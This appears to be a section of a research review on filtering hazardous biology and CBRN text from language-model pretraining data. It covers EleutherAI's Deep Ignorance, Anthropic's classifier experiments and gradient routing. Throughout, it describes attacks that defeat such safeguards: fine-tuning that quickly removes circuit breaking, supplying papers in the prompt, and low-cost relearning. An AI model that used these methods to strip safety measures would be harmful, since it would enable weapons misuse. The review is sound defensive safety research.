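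The extra weak filter removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the blocklist, yet it achieved roughly 60% of the strong filter's effect on each subset. Most of the relevant knowledge seems to be in a small core of documents, with the rest spread thinly over many more. A developer who wanted cloze scores at chance would have to remove many of those documents too, or find a classifier that identifies them more precisely.

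EleutherAI also released versions of some models from before annealing. On the cloze subset, the unfiltered model scored 36.1% at that point and the model with blocklist filtering scored 25.7%, so nearly all of the final gap existed before annealing. Annealing raised the unfiltered model's score on the robust subset by almost five points but barely changed its cloze score, so some of that gain may reflect practice with exam questions rather than new knowledge of biology. The team did not train a model with filtered pretraining data and unfiltered annealing data, so the results can't show how much knowledge a developer would let back in by filtering only the main corpus.

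### Scores on general knowledge

PIQA tests common sense about everyday physical tasks, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. All six models' HellaSwag scores are within 0.6 points of each other. PIQA scores vary a little more, but four of the five filtered models scored above the baseline, so neither test shows any sign of damage from filtering.

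LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when a reader could do so only by following the whole passage. The weak filter appears to raise this score by seven points, which accounts for nearly all of the weakly filtered model's higher average across the four general benchmarks (57.9%, against 56.1% for the baseline). The gain is probably not a benefit of filtering, because LAMBADA scores also vary this much for other reasons. O'Brien and colleagues report a baseline score of 47.1% in one table and 51.9% in another. The unfiltered model scored 63.0% before annealing, and the extra multiple-choice training raised the baseline's score from 51.9% to 61.6%.

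The effect on MMLU is the hardest to judge. The strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as a slight regression. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error alone would not normally produce a gap that large. But scoring the same model twice can also give slightly different results, and the baseline's MMLU score is 44.9% in one table and 45.7% in another.

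Differences between training runs seem to matter more. Before annealing, the unfiltered model scored 42.8% on MMLU, the model with blocklist filtering scored 43.5%, and the model with both filter stages scored 41.0%. The blocklist alone removes everything the two stages together remove, and much more. Removing more text is unlikely to leave a model better informed, so the 2.5-point gap between the two filtered models probably reflects chance differences between runs. If so, the strong filter's loss of 1.7 points could be due to chance too.

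There is still some reason to suspect that filtering slightly lowered MMLU scores. Two of the five filtered models had only blocklist filtering in annealing, which removed the most scientific text at that stage, and they had the two lowest scores, both 43.2%. If the drop is real, it is between one and two points, and the weak filter avoided most or all of it.

### Did harmless biology survive?

O'Brien and colleagues report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities" in their summary of the results, and elsewhere refer more precisely to "non-bio capabilities". Neither statement covers harmless biology, where a biology filter is most likely to do damage.

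Deep Ignorance tested its models on MMLU, split into a set of 53 subjects without biology and a set containing only high-school and college biology. It reported both results as bars in a chart, without exact figures, and judged the effects on general capabilities to be minor. O'Brien later wrote that the filter had brought WMDP scores close to chance without notably lowering MMLU biology scores.

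This evidence can rule out a collapse in school and undergraduate biology, but not a moderate loss. The two biology subjects have 454 questions in total, so each model's score has a standard error of over two points. Chance could easily produce a five-point drop or hide one. The overall MMLU score doesn't help, because those questions make up only 3% of the benchmark. If the weak filter had lowered the model's biology score by ten points, its overall score would have fallen by about 0.3 points, which is well within the noise.

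By the same arithmetic, biology alone can't explain the strong filter's lower MMLU score. The four subjects left out of the non-biology set make up about 5% of the questions, so their scores would have to fall by about 33 points to lower the overall score by 1.7 points on their own. That would probably put them below chance. Part of the loss must come from other subjects, perhaps medical ones such as anatomy and clinical knowledge, or from differences between runs.

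Two of those four subjects, virology and medical genetics, are in neither set. The team left them out of the biology set because they overlap with WMDP, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure knowledge that the filter should not affect. But harmless virology is closest to the target domain, and a vaccine researcher would want to know how much of it the model had lost. High-school questions about cell division are a poor way to measure that loss. The filter removed papers on hepatitis B and Crohn's disease, and the published tests of harmless knowledge barely cover material at that level.

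O'Brien later said that replacing flagged documents with extra general biology had offset most of the loss in harmless knowledge caused by filtering. The published scores are consistent with this. The model trained with the weak filter, which used replacements, scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU than the one trained with the strong filter. But the weak filter removed only about half as many annealing documents, which could also explain the gap, and no two models differ only in the replacements.

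This is still useful to developers because it suggests that how much performance a model loses from filtering depends partly on what replaces the removed text, and that cleared scientific papers are a good choice. Another team that used the same filter but replaced the removed text with ordinary web pages could find a larger loss.

### Circuit breaking on the same baseline

Methods that change a finished model are an alternative to filtering, and they do not require a new pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to six of the 32 layers of their unfiltered baseline. They also tried a version with latent adversarial training, in which an algorithm disturbs the model's activations during training in ways that tend to bring out the unwanted knowledge, and the model learns to suppress it despite the disturbance.

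| Safeguard | Robust subset | Cloze subset | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 55.8% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 55.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.9% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% | 50.5% |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% | 54.9% |
| Weak filter and circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 41.5% | 54.4% |
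| Strong filter and circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 39.5% | 48.0% |

Circuit breaking did better than filtering on multiple choice. With adversarial training, it brought the robust score to within three points of chance, while the better of the two filters left it nine points above chance. Deep Ignorance concludes that filtering did slightly better on cloze questions. That is true when the filters are compared with plain circuit breaking, although the weak filter's lead is close to the noise. It is not true for circuit breaking with adversarial training, which scored 24.4%, the same as the strong filter and a little lower than the weak one.

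The two methods probably differ on multiple choice because circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of any text that resembles the target domain, including the question and the four options. The model then has trouble even ruling out an implausible answer. A filtered model processes the same text normally and can still use clues in the options. If so, part of circuit breaking's advantage on the robust subset comes from impairing the model's ability to take the test, rather than from a greater loss of biology knowledge.

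The two methods also have different side effects. Plain circuit breaking lowered HellaSwag by more than five points, far more than any filter did, although that test has nothing to do with biology. Adversarial training reduced this damage to less than a point but left MMLU about two points below the baseline. The weak filter had no measurable effect on either test. Combining the strong filter with plain circuit breaking reduced multiple-choice accuracy to exactly 25%, but it also lowered MMLU by over five points and HellaSwag by almost eight.

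The team also tried to extract the knowledge with prompts alone. In one attack, they placed 16 example questions with correct answers before each test question. Filtering resisted this better than no safeguard but worse than circuit breaking. In the other, an algorithm searched for a string of characters that would make the model more likely to answer correctly, and filtering did better on average.

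On these results alone, a developer with a finished model would have little reason to start again with filtered data. Circuit breaking with adversarial training did at least as well as the strong filter on both subsets, though the model lost a modest amount of general knowledge. The main argument for filtering is that fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking. The decision is easier for a developer who has not begun pretraining, because the filter adds little to the cost of pretraining and does not rule out circuit breaking later.

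### How far the results carry

Every model in the experiment has 6.9 billion parameters, and every filter targets the same area of biology. Filtering may work differently for chemistry and cybersecurity. Offensive cybersecurity shares much of its vocabulary with ordinary programming, and O'Brien thinks it may be hard to filter out without harming general software skills, though he had expected the same problem with biology.

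The models handle only text, and the team did not instruction-tune them. EleutherAI warns that they do not follow instructions and often repeat themselves, so the tests consist of short questions with fixed answers.

They are also weak for their size, because the team stopped training early and used the remaining budget to train additional filtered models. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size, scored 58.3% on the robust subset, against 43.2% for the baseline in the same comparison. Even the smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 52.4%. Both were trained on far more text. Training a filtered model on more text would also expose it to more of whatever the filter misses, so it might end up with more of the target knowledge than these models did.

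O'Brien and colleagues tuned the filter very little, partly to avoid fitting it too closely to the test. This makes the results more trustworthy. A better classifier might remove the same knowledge while discarding much less harmless text, and the team regards building one as an ordinary engineering problem.

Even with a better classifier, a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from the text that remains. A reader of O'Brien's announcement argued that, to prevent this, a developer would have to remove general science too, or weaken the model's ability to reason. The experiment offers little evidence either way, because a model that gets fewer than half of MMLU's questions right is unlikely to manage such a reconstruction, even if a model that can solve research problems could. Testing the objection would require using the same filter on the training data of much stronger models,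 and asking questions that reward working out an answer rather than remembering it.

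## Deep Ignorance: fine-tuning, supplied text and false documents

A model can score low on a biology test because it never learned the answers, or because it learned them but something prevents it from giving them. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can keep training them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to give their filtered models the missing knowledge, first by training them further and then by putting the relevant text in the prompt.

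### Fine-tuning on harmless text

The team fine-tuned its models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not improve, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though the articles had almost nothing to do with biological weapons.

General encyclopedia articles could not have taught a model expert virology that fast. The circuit-broken models must have kept the knowledge from pretraining, and the extra training removed whatever was blocking it. Yet before fine-tuning, they had scored lower than the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, so a low score alone doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or has it but can't use it.

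Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, and they could remove circuit breaking this way without noticing. An attacker could do the same on purpose without having any hazardous text. Filtering holds up much better under this kind of fine-tuning because there is no added safeguard to weaken.

The team also searched for hidden knowledge by altering the models' activations to improve their answers as much as possible. This worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but not on cloze questions. If the changes had uncovered stored facts, cloze scores should have risen too. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the changes taught the models general tricks for choosing among options, which fits the weaknesses they had already found in WMDP-Bio.

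### Fine-tuning on the target domain

For a harder test, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the target papers that accompany WMDP. Two passes through the papers came to 305 million tokens over about 10,000 training steps. They compared this with ten earlier studies that had tried to draw hazardous biology out of models with at least a billion parameters. The longest run in those studies was 3,000 steps, and several stopped before 20.

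Every model's score rose. O'Brien and colleagues report in their blog post on the project that the filtered models still ended noticeably below the unfiltered baseline, while the circuit-broken model returned to the baseline's level after only a little training. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model may have made it slightly more resistant.

The filtered models recovered slowly and incompletely, which looks more like learning than like the return of hidden knowledge. They still did worse than the baseline even though the papers they were trained on included the ones WMDP's writers had used for their questions, so they saw many of the answers. As in the experiments with invented facts, each exposure probably added only a little, and the fine-tuning text had only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training.

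Still, the scores did rise, and the team writes in its blog post that the filtered models have tamper resistance rather than "tamper-robustness". It does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. In the University of Oxford's press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, co-author Stephen Casper says that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong, since further training did teach the models some of what the filter had kept out. Casper and colleagues later wrote more cautiously in their review of open-weight safety that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. On this view, the most a developer can do is make the process burdensome.

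### How much of a burden is it?

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not a large amount, and that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 and conclude that an attacker could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. That conclusion goes further than the original results, because the filtered models never reached the baseline. Full recovery would require more training, and the original experiment does not show how much. But even at ten times the price, the attack would cost far less than training such a model from scratch.

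O'Brien and colleagues argued that the main obstacle for an attacker would be data. They noted that WMDP and its accompanying corpora cost more than $200,000 to make, and inferred that good fine-tuning text might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. Dangerous text might be harder to obtain than the fairly harmless papers in their experiment.

The second point is more persuasive than the first. The $200,000 spent on the benchmark also paid for experts to write and check thousands of questions, which an attacker would not need, and the biology papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. The price of the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of what a training set would cost. The team accepts that nobody understands well how the effort spent on a dataset affects what a model learns. Maiwald and colleagues also qualify their own estimate,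 which assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a language model.

In their main experiment, they trained protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences rather than ordinary text, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely intact. Fine-tuning on the removed families then restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of at most about $80 for the largest model, which had three billion parameters. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), which summarises this work, calls the safeguard "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

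The protein models recovered fully where the *Deep Ignorance* models did not, but their fine-tuning runs were also about seven times as long relative to the length of pretraining. The *Deep Ignorance* models might also have caught up with more training. The protein results offer developers some encouragement, because larger models needed more fine-tuning to recover. The amount was still small at three billion parameters, though, and it is unclear whether the trend continues in language models hundreds of times larger.

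### Does slow relearning show that knowledge is missing?

The released *Deep Ignorance* models let other researchers check this. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that removing a model's knowledge does not guarantee anything about how fast it learns, because the two are separate properties.

They make the point with a model that has a single weight, *a*. The input *x* is either −1 or +1, the correct answer is *x* itself, and the model outputs *a* × *x*. If *a* is 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The error is

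loss = ½(*a* − 1)²

and its slope at *a* = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore moves *a* from 0 to 1, and the model is now always right. It went from complete ignorance to complete knowledge in one step. Virology obviously involves more than one number, so the example does not show that a filtered language model will learn quickly. It shows only that ignorance by itself does not rule this out.

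Rosati and colleagues then briefly fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the strongly filtered one, and measured their accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions used in training and on others held back. With the weights as released, the filtered model learned more slowly and reached 45.3% on the held-back questions, against 60.0% for the unfiltered model. The researchers also changed the filtered model's weights in a way that left its outputs the same but affected how it responded to training. After fine-tuning, this altered version matched the unfiltered model on the training questions and scored 54.0% on the held-back ones. A similar change to the unfiltered model slowed its learning so much that it scored 42.7% on the held-back questions, lower than the filtered model as released.

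They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for such changes. These numbers do not fully support that conclusion.

The altered filtered model still trailed the unfiltered model by six points on questions it had not trained on, which are the better test of knowledge. Only the filtered model was altered to learn faster, though an attacker could try to do the same to the unfiltered one. A model trained on WMDP-Bio questions can also improve its score by learning to prefer long answers, which requires no knowledge of biology.

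The result for the slowed unfiltered model is harder to dismiss, because that model was pretrained on the hazardous text yet relearned as slowly as a model that was not. Slow recovery is therefore weak evidence that knowledge is missing. The argument that filtered models lack this knowledge now relies more on the WikiText result, which does not depend on speed in the same way. Rosati and colleagues say that their result limits what a developer can guarantee but does not make filtering useless.

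### Answering with the text supplied

A model can use a fact in its prompt without having learned it in training. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers on target topics. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial after reading it. Each model took the test twice, without the abstracts (closed-book) and with them (open-book).

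The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstracts but almost as well as the baseline with them. The team suggests that a small gap remained because the best answers draw on both stored knowledge and the supplied text.

Unlike filtering, circuit breaking helped against supplied text but not against fine-tuning. It impaired the models' handling of the subject itself, so they often failed even when the text contained the answer. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against either attack alone, but no defence withstood fine-tuning followed by supplied abstracts. This follows fairly directly from the earlier results, since fine-tuning easily removes circuit breaking and leaves a filtered model that can still use the abstracts.

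The open-book test resembles a search tool that always returns exactly the right passage. Real searches return irrelevant, conflicting and incomplete results, and a model with no background in the subject might be worse at sorting through them. The questions were also designed to be easy once the model had the abstract. They only required finding an answer in a paragraph, not combining several papers or noticing that one of them is wrong. A filtered model might fall further behind on those harder tasks, but the experiment did not test them.

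The filter removed web pages and published papers from the pretraining data, but a model that can search the web can find many of the same documents. For such a model, filtering protects mainly against the use of facts that are hard to find or that the user doesn't know to look for.

O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage in this for companies that keep their weights private. Such a company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use research only for trusted users who need it, such as vaccine laboratories. The company would also have to control what users can put in the prompt, because anyone who already had the papers could paste them in.

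### Training on false biology

Adding false information about dangerous pathogens to the training data might help more than only leaving out true information. The model would give an attacker bad advice, and further training would have to correct its mistakes as well as fill the gaps. Anthropic's alignment team had earlier shown in a proof of concept that training on invented documents could change what a model treats as true.

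O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two corrupted versions of the target papers. The weakly corrupted version contained errors meant to escape a non-expert's notice. The strongly corrupted version changed the text radically and repeatedly brought in high-school cell biology. The team mixed these documents into the annealing data of filtered models.

Deep Ignorance found no convincing benefit from training models on false documents. The documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to improve on multiple-choice questions during fine-tuning. On the other tests of hazardous biology, the documents raised scores more often than they lowered them.

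The team offers two explanations. First, text that sounds like biology may have made the models more familiar with the field's language, and so better at exploiting clues in the test, without teaching them anything true. Second, the errors were probably inconsistent because Claude rewrote each paper separately. Two documents might give different false accounts of how a virus spreads, leaving the model with no consistent belief to learn. The rewritten papers may also have kept some correct details, especially in the weakly corrupted version, although the team does not report checking for this.

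If false biology can raise a filtered model's score by making the model familiar with the language of the field, some of the improvement after fine-tuning on real papers may have the same cause. The filtered models would then have regained less knowledge than their scores suggest. Fine-tuning them on harmless biology papers would help separate the two effects, but the team used general Wikipedia articles as its harmless text.

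### O'Brien's change of view

In a footnote, "Deep Ignorance" (2025) plays down the danger of supplied text. It argues that an attacker with a search tool that finds hazardous information can read that information directly, so the model adds little.

O'Brien no longer accepts this. In autumn 2026 he wrote that the paper had presented filtering too favourably and should have put more weight on how an attacker could get around it. He said he had focused too much on the chatbots of mid-2025, which gave no obvious help to someone who already had the relevant documents, but had since changed his mind because of agents. He knows how to code, yet he still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an attacker who has the right papers could still benefit greatly from a model that reads them, plans the work and carries out parts of it.

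The 2025 paper already reported that filtered models could use supplied text and that no defence survived the combined attack. O'Brien's estimate of how much those failures matter had changed, though the experimental results had not, and the new estimate has some independent support. Zhang and colleagues found that novices did far better on computer-based biology problems with a model than with the internet alone, so being able to look something up was clearly not equivalent to having a model's help. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used older models, found a much less certain advantage.

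O'Brien now thinks that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models become more capable. He believes a lasting solution would have to stop an open-weight model from learning the dangerous material later or reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt, which would require new science rather than larger versions of known methods. He also worries that companies treat filtering as a robust safeguard. One reader replied that this was unfair because open-weight developers had said too little about filtering. However, the AI Security Institute notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights.

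Experiments on the *Deep Ignorance* models can't establish how serious the problem is in practice, because the models have no instruction tuning and can't work as agents. Their open-book scores show only that they can find an answer in a short passage. A better test would give a capable filtered model and its unfiltered baseline the same documents and the same long task, and measure how much the missing background knowledge slows the filtered model.

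## Anthropic's experiment with CBRN text

In August 2025, the month EleutherAI released *Deep Ignorance*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pretraining data. Filtering lowered the model's above-chance score on WMDP by about a third, which was less than three percentage points because the unfiltered baseline did so poorly on the test. To the team's surprise, the filter stopped working when they added their most accurate classifier to it.

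### The pairs of models

The team trained its models from scratch in pairs, one on the full data and one on filtered data with the same number of examples. It did this with three filters and at several thresholds. It describes the models only as "medium" in size, and does not give the number of parameters or training tokens, or the share of documents that the filters removed.

The team measured hazardous knowledge by accuracy on WMDP questions, with a few solved examples in the prompt. To measure harmless knowledge, it used the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU (which the team calls natural science), MMLU more broadly, mathematics, and perplexity on prose and code. WMDP has no radiological or nuclear questions, so the experiment did not test the filter on those subjects.

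### Classifiers from word lists to Claude

| Classifier | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| String match | Density of names from a list of hazardous items | Lowest |
| FastText | Learned weights for words and pairs of adjacent words | Far below any language model |
| Fine-tuned constitutional | A small language model trained on labelled harmful and harmless text | Moderate |
| Prompted constitutional | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules on what counts as harmful | High |
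| Holdout loss | The gap between two models' predictions of the document | High |

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs using a constitution, which is a written list of harmful and harmless categories. The company generates many example prompts and answers from the constitution, varies their style and language, and trains classifiers on them. Chen and colleagues took their fine-tuned classifier from this line of work. The prompted classifier needs no training because Sonnet receives the constitution as instructions.

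The holdout loss method compares an ordinary model with a "canary" model that specialises in harmful CBRN text. The team made one canary by fine-tuning and another by putting harmful documents in a model's prompt. If the canary predicts a document much better than the ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the harmful material. For example, on a paper about nerve agents, perplexity might be 12 for the ordinary model and 7 for the canary, while on a football report it might be 12 for both.

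### Scoring the classifiers

The team tested the classifiers on synthetic documents, the answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to WMDP questions (harmful) and MMLU science questions (harmless). It ranked the classifiers by F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the invented corpus of 1,000 documents described earlier, the strict filter has an F1 of 0.38 and the loose one has an F1 of 0.69, even though the loose one misses eight of the 20 hazardous documents. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit a developer who worries mainly about missed documents.

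Prompted Sonnet scored 0.96, barely ahead of the small fine-tuned model's 0.94, and would have cost too much to run over the whole corpus, so the team used the fine-tuned model instead. The team did not score the string match this way because its list covers only some kinds of harm. It also built two extended filters, one that added the string match alongside the fine-tuned model and one that added Sonnet as a second step.

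A high F1 on a small artificial test set is weak evidence of high precision on the web, where hazardous documents are rare. Suppose half the test documents are hazardous, and a classifier catches 96% of them while wrongly flagging 4% of the rest. Its F1 is 0.96. In a million web pages of which 1,000 are hazardous, the same classifier would catch 960 and wrongly flag 39,960, so its precision would be about 2%.

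Chen and colleagues read samples of the documents their classifiers had flagged and found the kind of material they wanted to remove. Precision on the real corpus was therefore probably much better than in this example. But reading flagged documents can't show how many hazardous ones the classifiers missed.

### From 33.7% to 30.8%

The fine-tuned classifier alone made the best filter. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The reported reduction of 33% counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing:

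- unfiltered baseline: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- share removed: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

Without the adjustment, the drop is about 9% of the baseline's accuracy. A test-taker who knew the answers to 11.6% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 33.7%, and one who knew 7.7% would score 30.8%. If the test consisted of WMDP's 1,681 biology and chemistry questions, the filtered model answered about 49 fewer questions correctly than the baseline.

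The team gives a margin of ±0.4 points for both accuracies without explaining what it measures. If it is a standard error, the drop is about five times its own standard error, and the share removed is probably between 22% and 44%. However, ±0.4 is too small to include the variation due to the choice of test questions, which for 1,681 questions has a standard error of about 1.1 points. It may reflect variation between repeated runs. Both models answered the same questions, so some of the variation due to question choice cancels out and the drop is probably real, but "a third" is a rough estimate.

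The highlighted result may also look slightly better than it should. The team highlights one of several thresholds, and if it chose that threshold after seeing the results, chance probably improved the result. Training a new pair of models at the 0.939 threshold would show by how much.

The bigger problem is that Anthropic's baseline had so little knowledge of the subject, scoring only 33.7%. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports about 82% on WMDP-Bio and 71% on the chemistry questions for one of Amazon's smaller commercial models. Even always choosing the longest option gets 46% on WMDP-Bio.

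The team did not report results on a repaired set of questions, so some of the baseline's 8.7 points may come from such clues rather than from knowledge. If four of those points came from clues and filtering did not affect them, the filter removed 2.9 of the remaining 4.7 points, or 62% of the knowledge measured. If filtering also made the model worse at using clues, the share was smaller. The true share could therefore be well above or below a third.

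Without knowing the model's size, it is also hard to predict how the same filter would affect a stronger model. The experiment is good evidence that the filter removed text that contributed to the WMDP score, but gives no reason to expect that a model capable of helping an attacker would lose a third of that ability.

### What stricter filtering costs

For each threshold, Chen and colleagues plotted the hazardous score against each harmless score, both relative to the unfiltered baseline. At a threshold of 0.939, they found no significant drop on any harmless test. At the other thresholds, prose, code, MMLU and natural science also showed little or no drop, while mathematics scores fell at some thresholds and rose at others.

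There is no obvious reason why removing text about weapons would improve a model's mathematics, so the swings are probably noise. Small changes on the other accuracy tests could therefore be noise too.

When the filter was too aggressive, performance on natural science fell most, as expected, because it was the retained domain closest to the filtered text. The team therefore compared its filters by how much each one reduced natural science performance for a given drop in the WMDP score.

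Still, the finding of no significant drop in natural science is weaker than it sounds. A model that scores 33.7% on WMDP is probably not far above chance on college chemistry either, so it has little harmless science knowledge to lose. If it scored 40% on the roughly 750 MMLU questions in school and college biology and chemistry, a two-point drop would be 13% of its above-chance score but only about one standard error. Perplexity on prose and code doesn't have the problem of scores close to chance, but a model could forget a lot of chemistry without getting worse at predicting novels or software.

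### A better classifier and a worse filter

Adding the string match to the fine-tuned classifier made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents that contained the listed names. Models trained with the two-step filter that added Sonnet scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained with no filter, which was unexpected given Sonnet's F1 of 0.96.

The slight rise may mean little with a baseline this weak. The failure to lower the score is harder to dismiss, since the fine-tuned classifier had lowered it when used alone. Sonnet's cost suggests that it reviewed only the documents the first classifier had flagged. If so, it could affect the result only by clearing some of them, and it must have cleared many of the documents from which the model learned the answers.

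Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Each synthetic document answers a single exam question, and its subject is plainly either hazardous or harmless. A web page might be a long thesis with one relevant section, or a forum thread that turns to the subject halfway through. A classifier can do very well on the synthetic documents but badly on real ones. Sonnet may also have had an advantage in the test because it had written the documents, though the team does not raise this possibility.

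They also suggest that harm in this field is too nuanced to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn the distinction from labelled examples. *Deep Ignorance* offers some evidence that prompted models can be useful for classifying real web pages, at least with a well-tested prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tuned a prompt for Llama 3.3 70B on labelled documents, then had the model label about 75,000 web pages. They used most of these pages to train the classifier in their own two-step filter, which worked. They added the pages to make the classifier's training data more like the corpus it would filter.

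Their keyword blocklist is a further reason to distrust F1, because it was an effective filter despite a mediocre score. Its low precision gave it an F1 of only 0.61 on a test set that included web pages, but filtering with the blocklist alone removed 46% of the baseline's above-chance score on WMDP-Bio. The two teams' F1 scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different test sets.

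Researchers who filter data for quality rather than safety have run into the same problem:

- *DataComp-LM* (2024) compares several ways of selecting good web pages for pretraining. A filter that asked a language model about each page agreed with human ratings better than simple fastText classifiers did, but it produced a worse model, which scored about 28.5% on a set of benchmarks against more than 31% for several of the fastText filters.
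- *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) reports that how well an image model recognises images does not predict how well it selects training data for other models. Mixing even a little unfiltered data into such a model's own training set immediately made it a worse filter.
- *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (2026) ranks five methods of selecting synthetic training examples for African languages. The method whose labels a judge model most often accepted produced slightly worse results than a naive baseline. Five methods are too few to measure a correlation well, but the result points the same way.

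Because a classifier's score is a poor guide, the only reliable way to judge a filter is to train a model on the filtered data and test it. This is slow and expensive. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may discover poor curation only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. Testing a filter on pairs of small models is cheaper, but the filter that works best for a small model may not work best for a large one.

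Chen and colleagues propose another approach, influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's performance on a given test. A developer could use them to remove the documents that give a model hazardous knowledge, including any that a classifier would label harmless.

### Comparing the effect with *Deep Ignorance*

| Filter | Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Points lost | Above-chance score removed |
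|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, threshold 0.939 | WMDP | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 | 33% |
| EleutherAI, strong | All of WMDP-Bio | 52.8% | 39.9% | 12.9 | 46% |
| EleutherAI, weak | All of WMDP-Bio | 52.8% | 41.2% | 11.6 | 42% |
| EleutherAI, extra weak | Robust subset | 43.0% | 38.0% | 5.0 | 28% |

EleutherAI's strong filter lowered accuracy by more than four times as many points as Anthropic's, but most of that difference comes from EleutherAI's higher baseline score. Anthropic's filter cut the above-chance score by 33%, which falls between the cuts from EleutherAI's most permissive filter and its two main ones. O'Brien welcomed that two teams had reached the same broad conclusion with different methods, and the table supports this, at least for multiple-choice questions.

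The remaining difference is small enough to be partly noise. If it is real, the most likely explanation is that the filters removed different amounts of text, but this is conjecture because Anthropic has not published how much its filter removed. Strictness mattered in EleutherAI's results, where the extra weak filter had a clearly smaller effect than the strong one. Anthropic's threshold of 0.939 doesn't show how strict its filter was, because thresholds can't be compared across classifiers.

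EleutherAI built its filter from the papers released with WMDP, so it may have been better than Anthropic's at removing the facts that WMDP asks about, but not necessarily better at removing dangerous knowledge in general. This is also conjecture, and testing it would require training models on the same corpus filtered each way, then giving them questions that neither team had used to build its filter.

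Other differences could affect the result in either direction. The teams used different corpora and models, and only EleutherAI is known to have added extra scientific text during annealing to raise its baseline. Anthropic's WMDP score also appears to include chemistry, which may be easier or harder to filter than biology.

Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning and the use of supplied text to future work, so the two experiments can't be compared on either. They recommend measuring how much of the reduction an attacker could reverse by fine-tuning the model or by supplying text. Because their filter lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, that measurement would need a much stronger baseline to be informative.

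## Small experiments in which some hazardous text goes unnoticed

Anthropic and EleutherAI could not count the hazardous documents their filters missed, but researchers who build a small artificial corpus know which text belongs to the target domain. They can hide some of the labels, filter using the rest, and measure how much the model learns from the text that gets through.

Most of the evidence comes from three teams working on alternatives to filtering. Each used a filtered model as the standard to match or beat, and two tested what happens when labels are missing. The filtered models had between 28 million and 300 million parameters, and most of the target domains were stand-ins unrelated to weapons, such as Spanish, multiplication and stories about forests.

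### Confining knowledge to neurons that can be deleted

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, left the target text in the corpus but controlled which weights it could change. For each batch of text, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which determines how far and in which direction each weight moves. Gradient routing shrinks or blocks parts of the gradient depending on the text's label. Labelled target text then mostly changes one part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

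In their main language experiment, the team did this in three steps:

1. They added extra neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. They trained the model on the whole corpus. On chosen words in labelled target stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so the extra neurons did most of the learning.
3. They deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on harmless text to repair the damage.

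The model had 28 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories written by a language model. The target domain was all stories containing the words "forest", "tree" or "woodland", or their plurals, which made up 20% of the training data. The team then hid the labels on some of these stories, so the filter removed only those still labelled and left the rest in the training data as if they were harmless.

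When every forest story had a label, filtering resisted relearning better than any other method. When some labels were missing, gradient routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, and the loss was still higher after the team fine-tuned each model on 64 forest stories. However, gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting harmless stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text the team had routed.

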